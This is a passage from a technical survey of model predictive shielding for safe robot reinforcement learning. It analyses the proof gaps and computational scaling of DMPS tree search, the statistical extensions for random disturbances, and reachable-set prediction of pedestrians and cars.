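In simulation, the five-step planner clearly outperformed the one-step planner. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because its worst-case bound applies the largest error to every plan. The bound therefore can't reflect cases like the point robot's, where the Q-function was more accurate one step ahead than at the start.

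The bound is also pessimistic because the proof drops I(s) and counts every state as if the shield had intervened there. If interventions account for only 5% of the weighted visits, keeping I(s) makes the bound 20 times smaller.

### Ten actions per node

Banerjee and colleagues assume that the planner is asymptotically optimal, meaning that ε_m goes to zero with probability 1 as the sampling limit grows. They don't say how quickly ε_m shrinks. Their experiments stopped after 100 node expansions, and the theorem gives no figure for the error that remains at that point.

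The published pseudocode doesn't satisfy this assumption for a fixed K. It samples K actions when it first expands a node and never adds more, so further rounds only explore what follows from those actions. Suppose 5% of the action range leads to a nearly optimal plan. With K = 10, the samples at the root all miss that 5% with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and more rounds wouldn't change this. With K = 100, the probability falls to 0.6%. So the theorem could still apply if K grew with the number of rounds, as in progressive widening, which *A0C* (2018) describes as letting the number of actions at a node increase with its visits.

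The pseudocode also lets a plan end before step n if its branch of the tree ends there, while the proof assumes plans of a fixed length. The bound for a two-step plan contains γ² instead of γ⁵, which makes little difference when γ = 0.99 but a large one when γ = 0.5.

Another difficulty is that ε_m is the largest error over all states, so the search has to work well in every state. At exactly 4 metres from the wall and 4 metres per second, the only safe action is to brake fully. A search that samples accelerations uniformly at random has no chance of picking that exact value. Slightly farther away, the range of safe accelerations is tiny, and for any fixed number of samples there are distances at which the search will probably find no safe action.

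When the planner returns no plan, the shield uses the backup policy. This loses little in front of a long wall, where hard braking is the only option. But a robot that could have braked hard and steered around an obstacle may lose a lot by only braking. The derivation doesn't cover this loss because it assumes the planner returns a plan.

### Routes the backup policy rules out

Step 3 of the derivation, which compares the planner's choice with the best sequence of actions, also has a gap. Banerjee and colleagues define V\* as the highest reward achievable from a state, without requiring the agent to stay in recoverable states. The best sequence may even pass through unsafe states, unless the reward penalises them enough. But the planner can use only recoverable states. If the best sequence leaves them, the planner will never find it, and its shortfall from that sequence won't go to zero however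 long it searches.

The planner can miss a safe route, as it did with the point robot. The search discarded the option of veering left without braking. That move would have taken the robot to (2, 1), where it could have slowed to 1 metre per second forward and sped up to 2 metres per second to the left, clearing the corner by half a metre.

That example also has good routes through recoverable states. In other tasks, the best route might require the robot to leave those states, perhaps to drive through a gap that closes before a more cautious robot could get through. If that route is worth 10 and the best route through recoverable states is worth 8, DMPS loses at least 2 in total, however many samples it uses and however long its horizon.

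The proof can be repaired by redefining V\* and Q\* as the best values achievable without leaving the recoverable states. The agent's Q-function must then approximate this restricted Q\*, and the plan's last action must also lead to a recoverable state. DMPS's regret is then measured only against other behaviour that the backup policy permits, so a robot with a very cautious backup policy could have almost no regret and still be slow.

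### Random disturbances

Two extensions of MPS account for random disturbances, such as wind, uneven ground or sensor errors, by simulating the backup policy many times instead of once, but both lose the hard guarantee.

In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, Li and Bastani assume the designer knows the probability distribution of the disturbances. Their backup controller plans a path to a resting point and corrects its course along the way. The shield simulates this N times with random disturbances and fits a box around the simulated states at each time step. It accepts the state if all the boxes lie in the safe region and the last one lies where a feedback controller can hold the system.

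This test can go wrong in two ways. The real disturbances may push the system out of a box, which has a probability of at most ε at each time step. Or the simulations may have been unrepresentative, so that the box is too small, which has a probability of at most δ. For a system with n state dimensions, Li and Bastani require

N ≥ (n · ln(2eN/n) + ln(4/δ)) / ε²

For four dimensions, this gives about 3,800 simulations when ε = δ = 0.1 and about 605,000 when ε = δ = 0.01. These figures are probably too low, because the proof uses n as the VC dimension (a measure of how flexibly a family of shapes can fit data) of boxes in n dimensions, while the textbook value is 2n. Using 2n nearly doubles the 3,800.

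Even with enough simulations, the guarantee covers only one step at a time. If the current state is recoverable with high probability, the next one probably is too, but the risk accumulates over many steps. With an independent 1% risk at each step, the chance of at least one failure in 200 steps is 87%. Li and Bastani acknowledge this limitation and say that no stronger guarantee is possible under their assumptions, since a large enough disturbance can always occur.

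The experiments used 1,500 simulations. By the paper's formula, this supports an ε of about 0.15 per time step, and the errors add up over the recovery, so the proof guarantees nothing for a recovery of six steps or more. To save time, the experiments also computed the boxes once, from a single starting state, and reused them everywhere, which the paper says breaks the guarantee. The shield still kept the system safe in all 150 runs of each of three simulated tasks, though a failure rate of up to about 2% per task would be consistent with that result. In the hardest task, the shield lowered the chance of reaching the goal by about 20%.

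Bastani, Li and Xu (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding*, use a simpler test that needs far fewer simulations. The shield simulates the learned policy's action followed by the backup policy, with random disturbances, and repeats this K times. It accepts the action only if every simulation ends safely. If the true probability of failure were more than ε, all K simulations would succeed with a probability below (1 − ε)ᴷ. The designer picks K to make this at most δ. For ε = δ = 0.05, K is 59. (The paper gives the values as 0.95, evidently a misprint.)

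Bastani and colleagues estimated how long both methods take to choose one action for the cart and pole:

| ε and δ | Simulations (K) in statistical MPS | Time, statistical MPS | Time, robust MPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 0.15 s | 11.88 s |
| 0.05 | 59 | 0.39 s | 56.92 s |
| 0.01 | 459 | 3.03 s | 1,958 s |

The gap widens as ε shrinks because K grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, while the number of simulations robust MPS needs grows with 1/ε². But even three seconds is too long to wait when a pole is falling over, and the wait only limits the risk to 1% per step.

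Bastani and colleagues also prove a guarantee for runs of unlimited length. They assume that the disturbances have a maximum size and that the equations of motion and their derivatives change at a limited rate. These assumptions let them compute a region around each resting point that no such disturbance can push the system out of. To keep the total risk below ε, the risk the shield allows at time t must shrink in proportion to 1/(t + 1)².

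The number of simulations quickly becomes impractical. For ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 114 simulations for the first action, about 26,600 for the tenth and 4.2 million for the hundredth. At the speed in the table, choosing the hundredth action would take more than seven hours. Bastani and colleagues expect practical implementations to keep the risk per step constant, which again gives only a per-step guarantee.

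Banerjee and colleagues believe that DMPS can be extended to random disturbances in a similar way, but leave this to future work. A tree search would have to run the statistical test on every action it samples, and each test has up to a δ chance of accepting an action that is too risky. With ten actions at the root, the chance of accepting at least one such action is up to 10δ. The planner might well choose it, since risky shortcuts often have high rewards. Dividing δ by ten for each test would restore the original confidence, but for ε = δ = 0.05 it would raise K from 59 to 104. The search would then have to simulate the backup policy 104 times for every sampled action, while DMPS now simulates it once.

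## How the cost grows with horizon and dimension

Jin and colleagues doubted that tree search would stay practical with long horizons and with many state variables and controls. Each extra step in a plan multiplies the number of possible plans, and each extra control makes good actions rarer among random samples. An extra state variable makes simulation slower and the Q-function harder to learn, but it does not add plans.

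### Longer plans

A search that tries K actions at each node and looks H steps ahead has Kᴴ possible plans. DMPS used K = 10 and H = 5, which gives 100,000 plans. The full tree has 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,110 nodes below the root. Each expansion adds up to 10 nodes, so a budget of 100 expansions covers at most 1,000 nodes, or 0.9% of the tree.

How much this matters depends on how the search distributes its expansions. If it spread 100 expansions evenly, it would almost complete the first three levels, which take 111. If it always went straight down, it would reach the fifth level after five expansions but would have followed up only one of its ten first actions. Monte Carlo tree search falls between these two cases.

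Banerjee and colleagues measured how the search cost grows with the horizon in a task with two thick rotating walls. For horizons from two to nine steps, they counted the expansions needed before the search had explored ten states at full depth. The count grew roughly exponentially with the horizon. With a horizon of H steps, going straight to full depth would take only H expansions if all the sampled actions passed the safety test, so most of the extra expansions went to other branches.

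Banerjee and colleagues ran unoptimised Python code on a single core, so their search could be made much faster. But with ten actions per node, a hundredfold speedup would let it complete only two more levels of the tree.

Shorter time steps also make planning harder. If a robot chooses among ten actions every half second, a plan for the next 2.5 seconds has five steps, and there are 100,000 possible plans. If it chooses every quarter second, the plan has ten steps, and there are 10 billion possible plans. Holding each action for two steps brings the number back to 100,000, but the robot can no longer plan such fine movements.

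### More controls

In the DMPS tasks with moving obstacles, the robots had only two controls, either acceleration in two directions or torque on two wheels. Robot arms often have six or seven joints to control.

Suppose each of d controls runs from 0 to 1, and an action is good if every control falls within a given range of width 0.2. A random action is then good with probability 0.2ᵈ, and at least one of K samples is good with probability 1 − (1 − 0.2ᵈ)ᴷ.

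| Controls | Share of actions that are good | Chance of a good one among ten samples | Samples needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 89% | 11 |
| 2 | 4% | 34% | 57 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 7.7% | 287 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1.6% | 1,438 |
| 6 | 0.0064% | 0.06% | about 36,000 |

*Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a random action falls within a distance ε of the best action with probability m, the probability that all K samples miss that neighbourhood is at most (1 − m)ᴷ. The value of a sampled action inside it is at most L·εᵝ below that of the best action, where L and β describe how quickly the value can change with the action.

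The table overestimates the samples needed for tasks that depend on only a few of the controls. If only two of six controls matter at a given moment, the other four can take any value, and 57 samples are enough again.

But safety may require several controls to be right at once. In the earlier wall example, about 27% of the robot's accelerations were safe. If a machine had six motors and each had to stay within a similarly narrow range, only about one random action in 2,800 would be safe. Ten samples would all be unsafe more than 99% of the time, and the shield would then use its backup policy. The machine would still be safe, but DMPS would behave almost exactly like plain model predictive shielding.

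Long plans make the sampling problem worse. With two controls and ten samples per node, a node has 0.4 good actions on average, so a full five-step tree contains an average of only 0.4⁵, or about 0.01, plans in which every action is good. With 57 samples per node, it contains about 62 such plans out of about 600 million. Replanning after every action helps because the robot needs only a good first action each time, but it still has to recognise that action, either by finding a good continuation or by using the Q-function.

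### Larger state spaces

Some planning methods compute a value for every state. If a robot has six state variables and the method divides each into 100 intervals, there are 10¹² states to process. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001) proved in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* that a planner can avoid processing every state by looking ahead only from the current one.

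Their algorithm simulates each of the k possible actions C times, which gives C random next states per action. It repeats this from each of those states down to depth H, where it sets all values to zero, and then works back up. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted average value of its C next states, and the value of a state is the highest value among its actions.

The running time grows with (kC)ᴴ, and neither C nor H depends on the number of states. C samples can miss almost all the possible next states and still give a good estimate of their average value, just as a poll's accuracy depends on how many people the pollster asks and hardly at all on the size of the country.

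The theorem gives explicit formulas for a plan within ε of the best possible value:

H = log(λ/V) / log γ, rounded up

C = (V²/λ²) · (2H · ln(kHV²/λ²) + ln(R/λ))

Here R is the largest reward per step, V = R/(1 − γ) is the largest possible total discounted reward, and λ = ε(1 − γ)²/4. For ten actions, R = 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 (a tenth of V), H is 79 and C is about 59 billion, so the running time is on the order of 10⁹³⁰. The theorem shows that a planner doesn't have to visit every state, but its formulas give numbers far too large to use for setting a computing budget.

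Kearns and colleagues suggest taking fewer samples at deeper levels, where errors matter less because of discounting. This reduces the running time to about the square root of the original. *Monte Carlo \*-Minimax Search* (2013) describes later versions that choose the number of samples adaptively or skip branches that cannot contain the best action.

They also prove that, for any planner, there are problems where the number of simulator calls it needs grows exponentially with the horizon. Their example is a tree with two actions at each node and a reward at one randomly chosen leaf. Nothing along the way indicates which branch leads to the reward, so the planner needs on the order of 2ᴴ simulator calls to find it. Once the leaf is chosen, the example is deterministic, so the result also applies to a perfectly predictable robot. Most real tasks do provide some guidance, such as a reward for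 moving closer to the goal.

The result about the number of states assumes that a computer can process any state in constant time. In practice, simulating a machine takes longer when it has more joints, and checking for collisions takes longer when there are more obstacles. The shield repeats both the simulation and the collision check for every step of the backup policy.

Kearns and colleagues set the value at the leaves to zero, so they need a horizon long enough for everything beyond it to be negligible. They mention that a planner could use an estimated value function there instead. DMPS does this with a learned Q-function, which is why it can plan only five steps ahead. But a network with 60 inputs has to learn from experience that covers a tiny part of the possible states, so its errors may be larger than with fewer inputs.

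For example, adding twenty obstacles that move along known circles would add twenty angles to the state. DMPS would still have 100,000 possible plans, although each one would take longer to simulate. The agent would also have to learn how those angles affect its future reward.

### Random outcomes

DMPS assumes that each action has only one outcome. If outcomes are random and the search samples C of them for each action, the number of branches at each step rises from K to KC. With K = 10, C = 5 and H = 5, the tree has 50⁵, or about 313 million, paths instead of 100,000.

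A hard guarantee must cover every outcome the model allows, whereas a few samples can be enough to estimate an average reward. Five samples will miss an event with a 1% probability about 95% of the time. If each of four pedestrians can make one of five movements, there are 625 combinations at every step, and a single dangerous one makes an action unsafe. To give a hard guarantee, a shield therefore has to check all the combinations or compute a region that contains them.

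### The cost of one decision

Each sampled action costs one simulated step plus up to N more for the recoverability test, so the time for one decision is at most

expansions × K × (1 + N) × time per simulated step

This leaves out the time to evaluate the Q-function once for each action the search adds. The recoverability test can finish early, so the actual computation time is often lower.

With 100 expansions, K = 10 and N = 20, the search simulates up to 21,000 steps. At 10 microseconds per step, that takes 0.21 seconds. The values of N and the time per step are invented, but they show how much each change would matter:

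| Change | Simulated steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21,000 | 0.21 s |
| The machine takes twice as long to stop (N = 40) | 41,000 | 0.41 s |
| 57 actions per node | 119,700 | 1.2 s |
| One simulated step takes a millisecond | 21,000 | 21 s |
| 104 simulations per test, to allow for random disturbances | 2.2 million | 22 s |
| The full five-step tree | 2.3 million | 23 s |
| 36,000 actions per node | 75.6 million | 13 minutes |

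The recoverability test accounts for 20 of every 21 simulated steps, but the safety proof requires it only for the ten actions at the root, because the robot carries out only the first action of a plan. Testing only those ten would reduce the simulated steps from 21,000 to 1,200. However, the search could then choose a first action because of a high reward later in the plan that the robot could reach only through an irrecoverable state. The shield would reject that part of the plan when the robot got there, and the robot might end up stuck.

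Running the search on several cores would also save time. One approach, root parallelisation, builds a separate tree on each core from the same starting state. In a board game, the program can then add up the results for each move. With continuous controls, however, each tree samples different actions, so the program needs a way to combine results for actions that are similar but not identical.

### When the search is misled

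An average-case calculation assumes that the search finds useful information along the way. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, constructed an example in which early results lead the search away from the best reward. The search moves along a chain of D nodes and can stop or continue at each one. Stopping immediately gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, and each later exit gives 1/D less than the one before. Only the end of the chain gives the full reward of 1.

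With five nodes, the exits give rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and continuing to the end gives a reward of 1. Every step toward the best reward therefore looks worse than exiting, until the last one. UCT, the standard upper-confidence search, returns to a branch it has rarely visited only when that branch's exploration bonus is large enough. The bonus grows with the logarithm of the number of visits, so this takes a long time, and the delays compound from one node to the next.

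Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected an error in the original proof and found that a variant of UCT with a faster-growing bonus needs at least 2¹⁰²⁴ simulations to reach the end of a 25-step chain. The paper's simplified formula gives a much smaller number at this depth, but solving its inequalities step by step confirms the 2¹⁰²⁴ figure. A search that tries everything level by level needs about 2²⁵, or 34 million, simulations for the same chain. With typical settings, the selection rule that AlphaZero uses needs at least 2²⁰⁴⁸ simulations for a 20-step chain.

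Ordinary UCT does even worse on long chains, though not on short ones. Solving Orseau and Munos's inequalities for UCT gives a minimum of 70 simulations for five steps and more than 10⁷⁹ for ten. A five-step planner is therefore fairly safe from such misleading rewards, but they could make a ten-step search useless.

Orseau and Munos note that the bound doesn't apply to a search that never revisits a finished path, which is possible when outcomes are predictable. The DMPS pseudocode doesn't rule out revisiting finished paths. The Q-function in DMPS could still help, because an agent that has learned what lies at the end of the chain will rate continuing more highly from the start, but it won't help if it also rates early exits more highly.

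Coquelin and Munos also propose a safer version of UCT with much larger bonuses near the root. Its worst-case loss over n simulations grows as about 2.4ᴰ·√n, apart from a logarithmic factor. But it explores the branches almost evenly for a long time, even if one is clearly better.

Moving obstacles can make planning hard for any algorithm. Reif and Sharir proved in 1985 that planning the motion of a rigid body in three dimensions among moving obstacles is PSPACE-hard if the body has a speed limit. The problem is therefore at least as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and most computer scientists believe that no fast algorithm can solve all such problems. It is this hard even when the planner knows every obstacle's path in advance. This is a worst-case result, so a robot crossing a room with three people may face a much easier problem.

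### Choosing better samples

Unlike the published DMPS search, progressive widening adds actions to a node as the search revisits it. *Gaussian Process Aggregation for Root-Parallel Monte Carlo Tree Search with Continuous Actions* (2025) gives the usual rule, which allows c·Nᵅ actions after N visits, rounded down. With c = 2 and α = 0.5, a node can have up to 2 actions after one visit and 20 after 100. This concentrates sampling near the root, where the search chooses the robot's next action.

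Progressive widening removes the fixed limit on the number of actions, but it doesn't make good actions easier to find. With the same settings, a node needs about 800 visits to reach 57 actions and 324 million visits to reach 36,000.

If outcomes are random, the search also has to limit how many next states it adds for each action. Otherwise, in a continuous space, it would keep finding new states and never return to one often enough to learn anything about it. *Action-Gradient Monte Carlo Tree Search for Non-Parametric Continuous (PO)MDPs* (2025) describes double progressive widening, which applies the same kind of limit to both actions and next states.

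Other methods use the results of earlier samples to decide where to sample next. Hierarchical optimistic optimisation divides the range of actions into cells and keeps splitting the promising ones. Each cell's optimistic estimate is the average result so far plus a bonus for uncertainty and an allowance for how much the value could vary within the cell. Cells with low estimates need no further samples for now. The method works only if similar actions have similar values and the designer knows roughly how similar.

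Voronoi optimistic optimisation (Kim et al., 2020) sometimes samples from the whole range of actions and sometimes only from the region closer to the best action so far than to any other action it has tried. To sample from that region, it can draw random actions until one falls inside, so it doesn't need to store any cells. The rejected draws take little computation because the program only compares distances and doesn't simulate those actions. Lim and colleagues later combined this method with progressive widening.

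A safety shield creates a problem for all methods that rely on similar actions having similar values. When the robot is 5 metres from the wall, the shield allows braking at 0.94 metres per second squared but rejects 0.93 and anything gentler. The best action may be right at this limit, where the robot slows least. With six controls, the best action could lie at a corner where six such limits meet, and only 1/64 of a small cube around it would be safe. Sampling near the best action found so far would still help, but the shield would reject most of those samples.

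A search can also improve a sampled action directly instead of drawing more samples to find a better one. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman mention VG-UCT, a 2020 method that adjusts sampled actions using the gradient of the value, which is the direction in which the value rises fastest. One gradient covers all the controls at once, so this can save many samples when there are six or more controls. However, the value has to change smoothly with the action, and the gradient may lead to an action that is better only than its close neighbours. Another option is to use trained networks that propose promising actions.

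### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers prove that planning can avoid exponential growth if the problem has a suitable structure. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman prove this for growth with the horizon. In an ordinary tree, each action has its own next states. Their method, Graph Sparse Sampling, draws one set of states for each time step and uses it to evaluate every action. It weights each state by how likely the action is to lead there, divided by how likely the method was to sample it.

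For a fixed list of actions, the number of states it needs grows with

d²·T⁵/ε²

apart from logarithmic factors and the size of the rewards. T is the horizon, ε is the allowed loss, and d is an upper limit on the weights. If d stays the same, doubling the horizon multiplies the number of states by 32 and the number of calculations by 512. In a tree with ten actions per node, going from five steps to ten multiplies the number of plans by 100,000.

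The constants are still large. For five steps, ten actions, rewards between −1 and 1, an allowed loss of 0.5 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound requires about 1.6 million states at each time step, even with the lowest possible weights. But in a simulated task with eight state variables and four controls, the method matched or outperformed tree searches while using only 512 states per step.

The weights can also make the bound depend on the number of state variables again. Suppose the outcomes of an action follow a bell curve in each variable, and the method samples from a curve twice as wide. The largest weight, d, is then 2 for one variable and 2⁸ = 256 for eight. Because the bound contains d², the weights raise it by a factor of about 65,000 when there are eight variables.

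In a deterministic system like the one DMPS assumes, each action leads to a single next state, and two actions rarely lead to the same one. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman handle this by treating each outcome as a small spread of states around that point. This adds an error to the estimated values, which they can limit if the values change smoothly. But a slight shift in position can determine whether the agent hits an obstacle, so a shield would have to run its safety test on the exact model.

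Two papers on teams of agents address the problem of having many controls. They treat the team's joint action as one large action, so the same mathematics could apply to a robot with many motors. Six motors with five settings each have 15,625 combinations of settings. *MALinZero* (2025) assumes that the reward is a sum of separate contributions from each agent, plus random noise. A planner for the six motors would then have to learn only 30 contributions, one for each setting of each motor, and the bound on its total loss grows with this number instead of with the number of combinations.

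Collision avoidance usually doesn't fit this assumption. Steering left can be safe at low speed but dangerous at high speed, so the value of steering depends on how hard the car is braking.

*NonZero* (2026) makes weaker assumptions about the reward. Its total loss over T rounds grows roughly as T³ᐟ⁴, and the bound doesn't depend directly on the number of controls. But the paper measures this loss against local maxima, which are joint actions that small changes can't improve. For a robot in front of a box, standing still could be a local maximum, because moving slightly to one side gains nothing and only a detour leads to the goal. A planner with this guarantee could get stuck in the same place as a shield that only brakes.

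*Value-Preserving Action Quantization* (2026) replaces the continuous action range with a short list of actions and runs Monte Carlo tree search over it. With enough computation, the search finds the best plan the list allows, but any loss from leaving out other actions remains. A regular grid wouldn't work well because five settings per control give 15,625 actions for six controls. The paper compares its approach with spectral expansion tree search, which uses a known model of the system's motion to build a small set of options and has a proven bound on the resulting error in value.

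## Predicting where moving obstacles can be

A pedestrian may stop, turn or speed up at any moment, unlike the gates and obstacles in the DMPS experiments. A shield that works among people has to plan around every position they could reach, and the area those positions cover grows quickly with time.

### A separate prediction for each step

A cyclist crossing the robot's path blocks any one spot for perhaps a second. If the planner treated her like a parked car, which blocks the same area for the whole plan, it would steer the robot away from a place she is about to leave, and perhaps into where she is going. The planner therefore needs her possible positions at each future step, and it must compare each planned state with the prediction for the same moment.

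Jin and colleagues define safety with a separate set of safe states for each time step, which allows for moving obstacles. But their planner checks predicted states against the obstacles' current positions, so they claim optimal plans only for stationary obstacles.

The reachable set of an obstacle at a given time contains every state it could be in, given where it might have started and everything it might do. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) explains that for many kinds of systems, no algorithm can always decide whether a state belongs to this set. Programs therefore approximate it, and a hard guarantee needs an over-approximation, which contains the whole reachable set and may be larger. A set that is too large may cause the robot to make an unnecessary detour, but leaving out even one possible position breaks the proof, because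 the robot may plan to be there at the same time as the obstacle.

The prediction also has to cover the time between steps. Suppose a robot and a cyclist are 2 metres apart in a narrow passage, each moving towards the other at 2 metres per second. The model predicts that one second later they will have swapped places and will again be 2 metres apart. A shield that checked only these two moments would miss the collision after half a second.

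### How quickly the sets grow

On a grid, suppose an obstacle can stay where it is or move one cell up, down, left or right at each step. After k steps it can be in any cell at most k moves away. There are 4 cells exactly one move away, 8 exactly two moves away, and so on, so the total is

1 + 4 + 8 + … + 4k = 2k² + 2k + 1

This gives 5 cells after one step, 13 after two and 25 after three. Jin and colleagues use the 25 to show how hard it would be to guarantee safety in their grid worlds, which have 36 or 49 cells. In the 7×7 grid, an obstacle that starts in the centre could be in 51% of the cells after three steps. In the 6×6 grid, at most 23 of the 25 cells are inside the edge, which is 64% of the grid. If an obstacle starting in the centre of the 7×7 grid could also move diagonally, it could be in any cell after three steps.

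In continuous space, a disc with a radius of 0.1 metres that can move in any direction at up to 1 metre per second could, after t seconds, cover any point within 0.1 + t metres of where its centre started. The area of this region is π(0.1 + t)², which is 0.03 square metres at the start, 3.8 after one second and 30 after three. If the obstacle is instead a spherical drone of the same radius and top speed, the region is a volume that grows with the cube of 0.1 + t, from 5.6 cubic metres after one second to 125 after three.

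A limit on acceleration makes the early sets much smaller, because nobody can reverse direction instantly. In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, Koschi and Althoff (2020) assume by default that a pedestrian accelerates or brakes at no more than 1 metre per second squared and walks at no more than 2 metres per second.

A person walking at 1 metre per second would be 1 metre ahead after one second if she kept her velocity. With the acceleration limit, she can be at most half a metre from that point, so her possible positions cover 0.8 square metres if we ignore the size of her body. With the speed limit alone, they would cover 12.6 square metres.

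But the distance she can gain by accelerating grows with the square of time. After three seconds, the acceleration limit alone gives a circle with a radius of 4.5 metres and an area of 64 square metres. Koschi and Althoff add a second circle by assuming that she reaches her top speed after one second and can then move at that speed in any direction. She must be inside both circles, which overlap in an area of 46 square metres.

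### Computing a reachable set

A circle is enough for a pedestrian who can turn in any direction, but most machines have more complicated dynamics. Set propagation handles these by moving a whole set of states forward one time step at a time, as an ordinary simulation does with a single state. Althoff and colleagues describe several ways to store such a set. A common one is the zonotope, which consists of a centre point and a list of vectors called generators. Each point in the zonotope is the centre plus the sum of the generators, each multiplied by a number between −1 and 1.

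Suppose someone is walking down a corridor. Her position is within 0.1 metres of 0, and her speed is within 0.1 of 1 metre per second. Written as (position, speed), the centre is (0, 1), and the generators are (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1). The program computes the set for one second later as follows:

1. **Move the set.** Each new position is the old position plus the speed. The centre becomes (1, 1), and the generators become (0.1, 0) and (0.1, 0.1). The second generator now affects position too, because a faster walker gets farther.
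2. **Add what she might do.** Accelerating or braking at up to 1 metre per second squared changes her position by up to 0.5 metres and her speed by up to 1 metre per second. The program appends the generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 1).
3. **Simplify if necessary.** The list has grown from two generators to four. When it gets too long, the program replaces some of the generators with a few that enclose the same points.

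The first numbers of the generators add up to 0.7 metres, the furthest she can be from the centre, so she is between 0.3 and 1.7 metres along the corridor. Repeating the steps gives a range from −0.3 to 4.3 metres after two seconds. In this example the ranges of positions are exact, but the set also contains impossible combinations of position and speed, such as gaining the full 0.5 metres without ending up any faster.

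In symbols, each step computes

Sₖ = reduce(M·Sₖ₋₁ ⊕ W)

The matrix M moves the set, W contains the effects of unknown actions, and ⊕ adds every point of one set to every point of the other. To cover the time between two steps, the program encloses the sets at both steps and adds a margin for curved paths.

Errors from simplifying can build up, which Althoff and colleagues call the wrapping effect. Suppose the dynamics turn a square by 45 degrees at each step and the program encloses the result in an upright square. Each new square has sides 1.41 times as long as the last. After eight steps the true set is back where it started, but the computed square has sides 16 times as long. For linear systems, the program can avoid this by moving the starting set and the effects of unknown actions separately and adding them only at the end.

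Steering makes a car's dynamics nonlinear. The program can approximate them with a linear model and add an error bound, but this bound grows with the size of the set of states. Althoff and colleagues list large starting sets in nonlinear systems as an unsolved problem. Linear systems are much easier, and specialised methods can handle linear systems with more than 1,000 state variables.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

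Hamilton-Jacobi methods describe the reachable set with a function that is zero or negative inside the set and positive outside. They find this function by solving a partial differential equation, usually on a grid of points covering the state space. The methods can handle complicated nonlinear dynamics and oddly shaped sets. They can also treat the robot and the obstacle as opponents in a game, and find the states from which the robot can escape by reacting to whatever the obstacle does.

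The grid becomes too large as the number of state variables grows. An obstacle with four variables (two for position, plus speed and heading) needs 100⁴, or 100 million, points if the grid has 100 values for each. At four bytes per point, that takes 0.4 gigabytes. Adding four variables for the robot brings the grid to 10¹⁶ points, or 40 petabytes, and each further obstacle multiplies its size by 100 million. Describing the obstacle's position relative to the robot sometimes saves variables, but the growth is still exponential.

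A zonotope with four variables and 20 generators can be stored as 84 numbers. The program can compute the set for each obstacle separately, so ten obstacles take ten times as much work as one. However, a plan that avoids these sets cannot react to what an obstacle actually does, so it has to be safe against everything the obstacle might do. The Hamilton-Jacobi game allows reactions, so solving it can reveal escapes that the simpler check misses.

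### Roads and traffic rules

If a car's only limit were that it can accelerate or brake at no more than 8 metres per second squared, it could be anywhere within 36 metres of its expected position after three seconds. Koschi and Althoff shrink such sets by adding other physical and legal limits. They compute several over-approximations, each based on some of the limits, and keep only the area where all of these sets overlap. The result is still an over-approximation, because a car that obeys every limit must be inside every set.

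The following example uses their default values for a car travelling at 10 metres per second on a road with a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour and a single lane 3.5 metres wide. The positions are those of the car's centre after two seconds.

| Limits | Possible distance travelled | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of at most 8 m/s² | 4 to 36 m, in a circle | 804 m² |
| The car also stays in its lane | 4 to 36 m | 112 m² |
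| It also doesn't reverse | 6.3 to 36 m | 104 m² |
| It also stays within 20% of the speed limit | 6.3 to 30.6 m | 85 m² |
| Its engine power is also limited | 6.3 to 28.5 m | 78 m² |

Assuming that other cars stay in their lane removes most of the area where they could otherwise be. Koschi and Althoff also use rules about right of way, turning and cutting in too closely in front of another car.

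If a program applies such rules by computing every place a car can reach and then cutting out the forbidden areas, it may keep places that the car could have reached only by driving through one of those areas. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) presents a method that removes the illegal behaviour, along with the places that can be reached only through it. Its example is a road with a no-passing sign.

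With these rules, the guarantee holds only if other people obey them. Koschi and Althoff aim for what they call legal safety, meaning the automated car does not cause an accident. They argue that a guarantee under legal assumptions is better than none. If someone breaks a rule, their program drops that assumption for that person, as does CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a tool based on the same approach. Dropping an assumption makes the predicted area larger and leaves the car less room.

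This correction comes only after the sensors detect the violation. If a pedestrian suddenly sprints, the car is already following a plan based on the assumption that she could not. Raising the assumed limits in advance would solve this, but it would enlarge the set for every pedestrian.

### Checking a tree against the sets

DMPS could use these sets with a small change to its recoverability test. The new test also receives the step number k, so that it can look up where the obstacles might be at that time:

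```
recoverable(state, k):
    repeat N times:
        if the robot's path since step k-1 crosses blocked[k]: return no
        if the robot can stay safe here for good: return yes
        state = next_state(state, backup_policy(state))
        k = k + 1
    return no
```

Before the search begins, the program computes each area blocked[k], which contains every place an obstacle could occupy between steps k − 1 and k. A search five steps deep with a backup test of up to 20 steps needs 25 sets per obstacle, because the test also has to follow the backup policy from the deepest nodes.

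These sets depend on time but not on the robot's actions, so every node at the same depth can share them. As with obstacles on known paths, extra pedestrians make each simulated step slower to check but don't add plans to the tree.

If the tree instead branched on the pedestrians' moves, the 625 combinations in the earlier example of four pedestrians would multiply the robot's ten actions at every step, giving 6,250 branches per node and about 9.5 × 10¹⁸ paths through a five-step tree. However, this branching would let the robot plan to go left if a pedestrian stops and wait if she keeps walking, whereas a plan checked against the sets has to be safe in both cases.

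A place can be safe at one depth of the search tree and unsafe at a deeper one. If a disc moves at up to 1 metre per second, a point 2 metres away from it is safe after one second but not after three. Because the disc could also stay still, the set of places it could be always includes the places it could have been earlier, so waiting for it to pass cannot make a plan safe.

Waiting can help the robot get past the car in the table. Even if the car brakes as hard as possible, its centre will be 5 metres further on after 0.7 seconds. If the car is 4 metres long, its rear will then be 3 metres ahead of where its centre started, and the robot can safely cross there because the car is not allowed to reverse.

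Some tree searches instead use velocity obstacles, which rule out robot velocities that would lead to a collision within a set time.

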